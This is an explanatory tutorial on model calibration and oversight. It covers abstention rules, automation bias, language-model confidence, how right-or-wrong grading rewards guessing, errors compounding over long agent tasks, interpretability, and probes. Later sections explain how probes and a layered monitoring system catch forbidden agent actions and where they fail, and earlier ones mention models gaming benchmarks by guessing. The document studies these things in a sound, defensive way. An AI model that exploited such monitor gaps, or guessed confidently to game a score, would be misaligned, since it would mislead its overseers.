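Rare events make the most important scores the hardest to check. Suppose that only 5 of 10,000 pumps have a score of 0.9, and 3 of those 5 fail. The observed rate is 30 points below the score, but this group adds only 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.00015 to the ECE. The result is also weak evidence of overconfidence, because even if the score were correct, three or fewer of the five would fail about 8% of the time. The utility is most likely to act on these pumps, but it would need outcomes from many more of them to know whether to trust a score of 0.9.

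### Rules that rely on the model's confidence

Many systems have a safeguard called abstention, in which the model passes a case to a person when its confidence is low, so how well the safeguard works depends on how well calibrated that confidence is.

Suppose the utility sends an engineer to inspect every pump for which the model's confidence is below 0.9, assuming that the other answers are right at least 90% of the time. But the model is overconfident because its logits are twice as large as they should be. Doubling the logits squares the odds. An answer that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, so the model reports a confidence of 0.94 and the engineer never inspects that pump. Every answer with a true chance above 75% passes the check, because odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, or a confidence of 0.9.

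The same overconfidence also makes the safeguard seem less necessary, because the model refers fewer pumps to the engineer. If the utility records true outcomes only for the pumps the engineer inspects, it will never collect the labels that could reveal the confident mistakes. Overconfidence can also prevent an alarm from going off if the alarm depends on a drop in average confidence.

### People who follow the machine

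A person who reviews every case could catch the confident mistakes, but people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it, which is called automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is, after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

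| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated, so the results don't show how often radiologists would follow a real product's suggestions. The study also compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so part of the gap may exist because the correct suggestions helped.

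A smaller study found less deference among experts and did compare readings with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so there could still be a modest effect on experts.

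People can also trust a model too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of algorithmic aversion, in which image readers reject the machine's information.

When radiologists defer to a model, they can miss its miscalibration, and the hospital's records may not show it either. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers, but only 80 are right. The radiologists accept all the right answers and half of the wrong ones, and the hospital uses their final reports as outcome labels. The reports then agree with the model 90 times out of 100, matching its stated confidence.

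## Do language models know when they are wrong, and what changes on long tasks?

A pump model gives each pump one score, so that is the number to compare with the outcomes. A language model answers in text, and researchers have at least three ways to put a number on its confidence in an answer. The same model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly overconfident by another.

### Three kinds of confidence

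- Token probability. This is the softmax probability of a token, meaning a word or word fragment. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B is the model's confidence in answer B. In free text, different wordings of the same answer share the probability. If "30 September" gets 0.45 and "September 30" gets 0.40, the model's confidence in the date is 0.85, although neither wording shows it. To get around this, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of the token "true". They call this P(True).
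- Agreement among repeated answers. Researchers ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the most common answer appears. Eight matching answers give a confidence of 0.8. This takes ten times as much computing, and the count is noisy. If the model would give that answer 80% of the time in the long run, the result still has a standard deviation of about 0.13.
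- Stated confidence. The model writes "I am 90% sure" or "probably". These words are output like any other, and nothing forces them to match the other two numbers.

None of the three measures reveals a mistake that the model has learned thoroughly. If the training text often repeats a false date, the model may give that date a high token probability, produce it in ten out of ten answers and rate it as certain.

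Language models can express calibrated confidence in words instead of numbers. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) recalibrated the P(True) scores of Google's Gemini 1.0 models. They then matched the scores to phrases such as "highly unlikely", using a survey of the probabilities people associate with them, and trained the models to add the matching phrase to each answer. On new trivia questions, the phrases matched the share of correct answers well, and best when they came after the answer. The method needs informative P(True) scores. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the scores remained poor even after recalibration, so Chaudhry and colleagues left those questions out of the training.

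### Why next-word training favours calibration

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. The loss is logarithmic, as it was for the pumps, so an ideal learner would reproduce the frequencies in the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple reason to expect something similar from a real model.

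Take all the responses that the model considers fairly likely, meaning that their probability is above some cutoff. Suppose they get 70% of the model's probability in total but make up only 60% of the text. Now multiply the probability of each of them by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is still one. When s is 1, the slope of the loss is

0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10

If the slope is positive, making s slightly smaller would lower the loss. As long as the gap exists, training can therefore improve the model just by lowering these probabilities, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with almost no gap. Kalai and colleagues call the size of the gap δ. A small δ is a much weaker condition than a low expected calibration error (ECE), because it requires the totals to nearly match at only one cutoff.

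The best-known evidence is from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), from which Kalai and colleagues reprint two calibration charts for multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning.

### How later training disturbs it

A base model only continues text, which makes it awkward to use as an assistant, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a program adjusts its parameters to make high-reward answers more likely.

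Training a model with a reward that depends only on correctness can make its token probabilities overconfident. Suppose that on some type of question, the base model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each is right exactly that often. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, a model that samples answers with these probabilities gets an average reward of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A model that always picks the first answer gets 0.6. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 1, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time. Repeated answers will then all agree, so their agreement also overstates how likely the answer is to be right. Developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point, which weakens the effect.

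In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, with the models they were built from. They measured confidence by how much a model's ten answers to each trivia question agreed.

| Training for reasoning | Model | ECE before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
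| Examples, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 0.146, 0.120 | 68.1%, 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 0.114, 0.156 | 54.5%, 34.4% |
| Examples only | Qwen3-14B | 0.110, 0.183 | 60.6%, 62.3% |
| Examples only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.112, 0.127 | 64.3%, 58.6% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence improves calibration and that either half alone harms it. Qwen3-14B is the clearest case of harm, because its accuracy rose slightly while its calibration error grew by two-thirds. But the conclusion about the full sequence rests on one model. The researchers also compared finished models from different developers, so the models differed in training data as well as training route. They report how well a probe could read uncertainty from the models' internal activity, but nine of the ten figures are identical to the models' accuracy on the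 trivia questions, which suggests a mistake.

Comparing successive stages of the same model avoids some of these problems. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence, measured as the average probability of the chosen answer minus accuracy, was 9.3 percentage points higher after preference tuning than after supervised fine-tuning. The four models are closely related, so the result may not hold for others.

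Reinforcement learning doesn't have to harm calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, but adding a reward for calibrated confidence improved it without reducing accuracy. This suggests that the reward causes the damage. Some of the damage may also be easy to undo. Moon cites a 2022 study in which models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature, the constant that divides the logits.

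### New facts and hesitant answers

Fine-tuning on example answers can lead a model to make false statements even when the answers are all correct. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning on facts that were new to the model. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, this training can at first reduce the rate of false statements, but the rate later rises again. A plausible explanation is that the examples teach the model facts but also train it to guess. If a model has no information about a person's birthday and the example answer gives a precise date, the training rewards it for guessing precise dates.

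Preference tuning trains a model to give answers that raters prefer. Developers typically train a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' choices. If raters can't check a date and choose a firm answer over a hedged one 60% of the time, the usual formula makes the firm answer's reward higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, whether or not the date is right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists rewards for confident answers, regardless of correctness, among the causes of overconfidence. Moon's 9.3 points are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because preference tuning changes many other things about a model's answers.

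### Facts that appear only once

A base model will hallucinate, or make plausible false statements, even if its training text contains no false statements. Kalai and colleagues link the rate of hallucination to the number of facts that appear only once in that text.

Suppose the training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the next birthday from the same source then has about a 20% chance of belonging to someone the text hasn't covered. If many names have turned up only once, many others probably haven't turned up yet. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can only guess for those people, and a guess among 365 days is almost always wrong. The base model should therefore get about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

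The exact theorem is less strict. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of statements that appear once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training statements. If s is 0.20 and δ is zero, 100 million statements give a floor of 18%, but one million give only about 8%.

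The last term is there because a model can avoid these errors by being miscalibrated. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes a false statement, but it doesn't reproduce the frequencies in the text. A calibrated model can still hallucinate. It may correctly give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, but when it has to answer, it writes one of them with no sign that it is a guess.

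The floor applies to base models and to facts that follow no pattern. OpenAI stresses in its summary of the paper that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise says "I don't know".

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If models can abstain, something else must explain why they still hallucinate after post-training. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

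Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions without guessing. The first abstains on the other 400, while the second guesses and gets 40 of them right. The second scores 64% and the first 60%, so a developer who wants to top the ranking should prefer the second, even though it made 360 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues propose writing a confidence threshold t into the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

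p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score from answering if p = 0.8 | If p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −6.0 |

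(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) At a threshold of 0.9, the model that abstained would score 600 points, and the guesser would score 640 − 9 × 360 = −2,600.

Stating the threshold lets a model adjust how cautiously it answers, so the same model could in principle do best at every threshold. When the penalty is hidden, a model that suits a strict test will be outscored by a less cautious one on a lenient test.

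### Objections and tests

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's lack of knowledge and its incentive to answer anyway, without separating them in an experiment. The incentive also varies with the type of question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a random guess on a multiple-choice test always has a positive expected score, whereas a model needs some information to gain anything on an open question. A blind guess earns an average of 0.25 points on a question with four options and 0.003 on a question about someone's birthday.

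In an essay for The Conversation, Wei Xing doubts that better tests would be enough. He argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that working out whether a model is certain enough takes more computing than a quick guess.

Experiments that change the reward during training support the claim about incentives. In *KARL* (2026), right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. When the rewards were 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, models often ended up abstaining on every question. If a model is right 30% of the time early in training, its average reward for answering is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than the 0 it gets for abstaining, and once it stops answering it gets no further practice. But in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining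 reduced wrong answers without severe losses in accuracy, particularly in larger models.

Simply telling a finished model about the penalty for errors has worked badly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points. The models hardly ever abstained at any penalty.

Moon found that the wording of the prompt mattered far more than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with either an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Even then, the models did not appear to follow the threshold, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

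Moon then removed the need for self-knowledge by telling the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct. If that probability is 70%, a model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Moon calculates that even a fairly gradual response to the threshold would score 0.22, so poor self-knowledge can't be the only cause of the failure.

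Larger models do somewhat better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, made fewer errors when it was more confident, with a correlation of −0.97 between confidence and error rate across groups of questions. When given no confidence threshold for answering, it tended to abstain if its confidence fell below about 39%. It abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence too little weight, since an extra percentage point of confidence offset only 0.66 points of threshold. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues in 2026 also abstained more at higher thresholds, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than a model that never answered.

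### Confidence on a very hard exam

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on the expert-level academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). They asked each model to state its confidence and to answer or abstain under a stated penalty. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers scaled the scores for the size of the penalty, and a model that never answered would score zero.

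| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score from the model's own choices | Score if a program applies the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 85% | 0.74 | −0.80 | −0.12 |
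| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 0.84 | −0.85 | −0.17 |

Across all ten models, the ECE ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. These errors are very large, partly because the exam is hard. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right about 11% of the time without reasoning and 29% with it. About two-thirds of the improvement in its ECE then came from getting more answers right, and a third from lower confidence. Most of the ten are smaller or older models, so the figures don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 are calibrated.

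Wang and colleagues also used a program that accepted an answer only when the model's stated confidence was high enough to justify risking the penalty. This improved every model's score, and they conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't use it. On this exam, filtering by stated confidence avoided many errors, but all ten models still scored below zero, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

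### What long tasks add

These tests use short questions whose answers a grader can check. Developers also use language models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it, reading the error messages and trying again. A model that is reliable enough to answer one question may be far too unreliable for such a task, because errors accumulate over the steps.

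Errors can add up even within a single long answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains even one falsehood. If a biography has 20 facts, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, it has a 36% chance of being entirely correct.

Suppose the water utility asks an agent to rewrite the software that collects its sensor readings, and the job fails if any step goes wrong. If the steps are independent, these are the chances of success:

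| Chance that each step is right | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% | 0.004% |

A small calibration error per step can become a large one over a whole task. If an agent is 99% confident in each of 100 steps but right on only 98% of them, its confidence implies a 37% chance of getting every step right, when the true chance is 13%.

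The same arithmetic undermines abstention rules that are applied one step at a time. An agent that stops for help whenever its confidence falls below 0.9 could take 20 steps at exactly 0.9 each without stopping, yet have only a 12% chance of getting them all right. To be 90% sure of the whole task, it would need about 99.5% confidence at every step. To check confidence that high, the utility would need about 19,000 steps with known outcomes, enough to measure a failure rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points.

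Real steps are not independent, and this can help or hurt. An agent that runs its program and sees an error message can fix the mistake. In the example with 98% accuracy, repairing four out of five errors would raise the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly from 13% to 67%. But an agent also builds on its earlier output. If it misreads the sensor format in step 3, the next 97 steps may all look correct but be useless. The chance of success then depends heavily on whether the agent notices its errors, which single-question tests don't measure.

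Repeated runs of an agent can also differ, since an early random choice can change how the rest of the task goes. If an agent succeeds in 6 out of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 26% to 88%. Agreement among runs is much harder to use as a measure of confidence for agent tasks than for trivia questions, because ten programs that do the same job may share hardly a line of code, and someone has to test them to find out whether they agree.

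A person could instead check the record of what the agent did, but it may be too long to read in full. If one step in a 2,000-step run deletes a backup, a reviewer who reads 100 steps at random has a 5% chance of seeing it. A second model could read every step, but if it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, the reviewer gets about 20 false alarms per run. The written reasoning in the record may not help much. Yao and colleagues describe reasoning models that repeated the same flawed idea until they ran out of space, and others that gave a different final answer from the one they had reached in their reasoning.

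Even after the run ends, the utility may not know whether it succeeded. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, counts a repair as correct if it passes a set of tests, but a program can pass its tests and still fail on a case they leave out. New software for the sensors might work for months, then fail when the clocks change. As with the pumps, the outcome label arrives late, and by then other people may have altered the software, making it hard to tell whose mistake it was. The benchmark also gives an agent no credit for reporting that it couldn't finish. Kalai and colleagues name SWE-bench among the tests that should state a confidence threshold, because under its current scoring an agent loses nothing by submitting a repair that has a 5% chance of working.

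## What does looking inside the model add?

Many models get outcome labels late or not at all, so engineers also look for mistakes inside the model. This is easiest when the model is simple enough to read.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the best predictions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method learned rules that people could read. One of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

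Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide who needed a bed would have sent asthmatic patients home, where their risk is much higher.

A test on held-out records would not have exposed the problem. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% would die without it. A score of 0.05 is then perfectly calibrated on the held-out records, because those patients had intensive care too. In the talk slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that a model scores better on the test set if it learns such patterns. He considers such a model good for a health insurer, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

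The project's researchers knew how to correct what a neural network had learned about asthma, for example by removing that input. But they decided against using the networks on patients because they couldn't find out what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care that made them look safer than they were. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern, because they could change its asthma weight by hand.

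### Reading a more accurate model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions (GA2M), which has the form

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f can be plotted as a curve, or as a coloured map if it combines two inputs. The model has 46 single terms and 10 pairs. A patient's score is the baseline plus one value from each graph. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else about the patient is average, the total is −0.85, a risk of 30%.

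The readable model was about as accurate as the opaque ones. The table shows AUROCs for this task and for a larger one, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put it level with the GA2M.

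The second graph showed the asthma pattern. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk by Caruana, suggests that the old neural network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the method that learned readable rules had not found them.

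The graphs also showed a flaw in the records. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered zero whenever they considered the rate normal.

Experts can repair a GA2M by deleting or redrawing a graph. Each graph averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average score. But without its asthma graph, the model would give an asthmatic the same score as a patient without asthma who had the same readings, and that score is still too low for an asthmatic who stays at home. Almost none of the asthmatics in the records went untreated, so a doctor would have to estimate the right score.

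Reading a model has other limits. The graph for age jumps at 86, and Caruana and colleagues couldn't tell whether the jump occurs because doctors treat people over 85 differently or is an accident of the data. They warn that the graphs show what the model does, not what causes death. The model for returning patients has more than 4,000 terms, too many to inspect in full, so they examined only the six largest for each of three patients.

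### Should high-stakes models be readable?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues for using models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasons that a simplified explanation of an opaque model must be wrong for some cases, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself. She also disputes that readable models are less accurate. When the data is a table of meaningful inputs, such as age or number of previous arrests, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones.

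In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) argues that a model, like a medical treatment, should be justified by careful evidence that it works for a given purpose, even if no one can explain how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the action of lithium in mood disorders is still uncertain. Theories of how treatments work have often misled doctors, so a plausible explanation may create confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

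The asthma case supports Rudin's view if "validation" means a good score on held-out records, since the model's error would have looked correct on those records. London could reply that a good score doesn't validate the model for deciding which patients to send home. A trial of that decision would have been the right test, but it would have put patients at risk, and Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care just to get unbiased data is usually unethical. Researchers found the problem by reading the model, without harming anyone.

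Rudin's case is weaker for photographs, sound and text. A single pixel has no meaning, so a radiologist could not usefully check a graph of risk against one pixel's value. Outsiders also can't check a readable model if the company won't let them see it. The first Epic Sepsis Model was an ordinary logistic regression, but its formula was secret.

### Do people catch the errors of a model they can read?

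The doctors who spotted the asthma rule knew that asthma is dangerous. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's formula helps ordinary people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms), and others saw one that used eight. For each model, half the participants could see the formula and half saw only the prediction, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

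People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model. Everyone with a model would have done better on average by copying its predictions.

The last two apartments were unusual. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not use the number of bedrooms, so its estimate for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was $700,000 higher than for the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who could not (p = 0.003). For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, their final estimates were also further from the actual price, and people without any model were the most accurate. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American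 average, had similar results.

The cause seems to have been information overload. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and those who later saw the formula corrected its errors better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. These results suggest that a monitor should direct attention to unusual inputs as well as display the model. The participants were members of the public, not property experts, so the experiments don't show that a formula would distract a specialist.

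### Explanations of an opaque model

When a model is too large to read, engineers can compute a post-hoc explanation of its answers. Researchers did this for the COVID-19 models that relied on text at the edge of an X-ray, but they already suspected that the models were using a shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations also help someone who doesn't suspect a shortcut.

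The researchers added the shortcuts to the training data themselves. One dataset used X-rays of children's hands to judge their stage of development, and the researchers put a hospital's tag on every training image from before puberty. In other versions, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. A model counted as flawed if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time. It counted as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

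The researchers tested three types of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces a map of the pixels that matter most to an answer. They tried four versions.
- Concept activation estimates how much an answer depends on a concept, such as stripes, for which the user supplies examples.
- Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

With tagged images, the attribution maps highlighted the tag for a flawed model, but often for a sound model too. The table compares the maps with an ideal map that shows only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and values above 0.75 mean very similar. Each range covers the four versions.

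| Dataset | Flawed model | Sound model, which ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

For the dogs, a map that highlights the tag is hardly any evidence that the model uses it.

An engineer who didn't know about the tag might look only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of those images from flawed and sound models, and concluded that the maps did not reveal the flaw. For three of the four versions, the maps from the two models were only weakly similar, but an engineer has only one of the models and no way to know which kind it is. None of the methods reliably detected the blur, even when the researchers looked for it. Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the researchers tested for them specifically.

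In the last part of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model before. Some had a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
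|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation became less enthusiastic about the flawed model but did not reject it. The median rating fell below the midpoint only among people who had both a warning and concept activation. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to compare the methods and argues that some explanations may reveal an unknown cue. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, and many other explanation methods exist.

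### How a probe works

Concept activation relies on a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activity. Suppose a company wants to know when its language model is about to take an action that its instructions forbid. Engineers would build the probe in four steps:

1. Collect examples in which people have marked whether the action was forbidden.
2. Run the model on each example and record the numbers at one layer, a list h that may have thousands of entries.
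3. Fit a weight for each entry, leaving the model itself unchanged, so that P(forbidden) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) matches the marks as well as possible. Here w·h means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results.
4. Compute the same formula whenever the model is in use.

The last step adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, which is why a probe can check every action.

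The small network from earlier, which stores three pump faults in two units, shows what a probe can and can't read. An example probe for a blocked intake has weights −3 and 5.2 and a constant b of −3.

| Faults present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Probe's probability of a blocked intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Intake | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Bearing | 1 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Sensor | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.002 |
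| Bearing and intake | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The probe combines both units to identify a fault that can't be identified from either unit alone. But a pump with all three faults produces the same activity as a healthy one, so no probe on these units could tell the two pumps apart.

A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activity along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes.

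### A probe's own calibration

A probe learns from examples, so the same faults in the data can skew its confidence. Forbidden actions are rare, but engineers may train the probe on equal numbers of forbidden and permitted ones. Suppose that in use, one action in 10,000 is forbidden. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 that an action is forbidden in the training data, but the prior-shift correction changes those odds to 4 to 9,999, or about one chance in 2,500. Even a score of 0.999 corresponds to a true chance of only about 9%.

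Errors in the labels also carry over to the probe. If the people who marked the examples missed 30% of the forbidden actions, the probe learns scores that are 30% too low. If they staged the forbidden actions, the probe may learn to recognise staged scenes, the same kind of shortcut as the hospital tag. Because the formula is linear in the activity, it has no built-in way to become less certain when the activity is unlike anything in the examples. A new version of the model may also represent the property differently, in which case the old probe's test results no longer apply.

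OpenAI uses probes in a way that depends less on calibration. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system that the company published in October 2026. Its first layer consists of probes set to catch as much as possible, even if many alarms are false. A language model reviews the flagged cases, and a second one investigates those that still look suspicious. If an agent took a million actions, 100 of them forbidden, a probe that caught 95% of the forbidden actions and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would pass on about 10,000 cases, of which 95 would be real. A language model could review that many cases, but they would overwhelm a human. For its largest training runs and its internal coding work, the company skips the probes and uses the language model directly.

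OpenAI also reviews a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through, which provides labels for cases nobody would otherwise check. If the probes pass a million actions and the reviewers find two forbidden ones among 50,000, the probes probably missed about 40 in total. If the reviewers find none, the 95% upper bound on the total missed is still 60. Both figures hold only if the reviewers recognise every forbidden action they see.

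### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only what its makers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find features without labels, including ones nobody suspected. It is a second network, which engineers train on the activity of the first:

1. Record the activity h at one layer for a very large amount of text.
2. Convert each h into a longer list of feature values, f = max(0, W·h + c). The list may have many times as many entries as the layer has units.
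3. Rebuild the activity from that list. Each feature has a fixed direction d, and the rebuilt activity ĥ is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value (usually plus a constant).
4. Adjust W, c and the directions to lower |h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the feature values).
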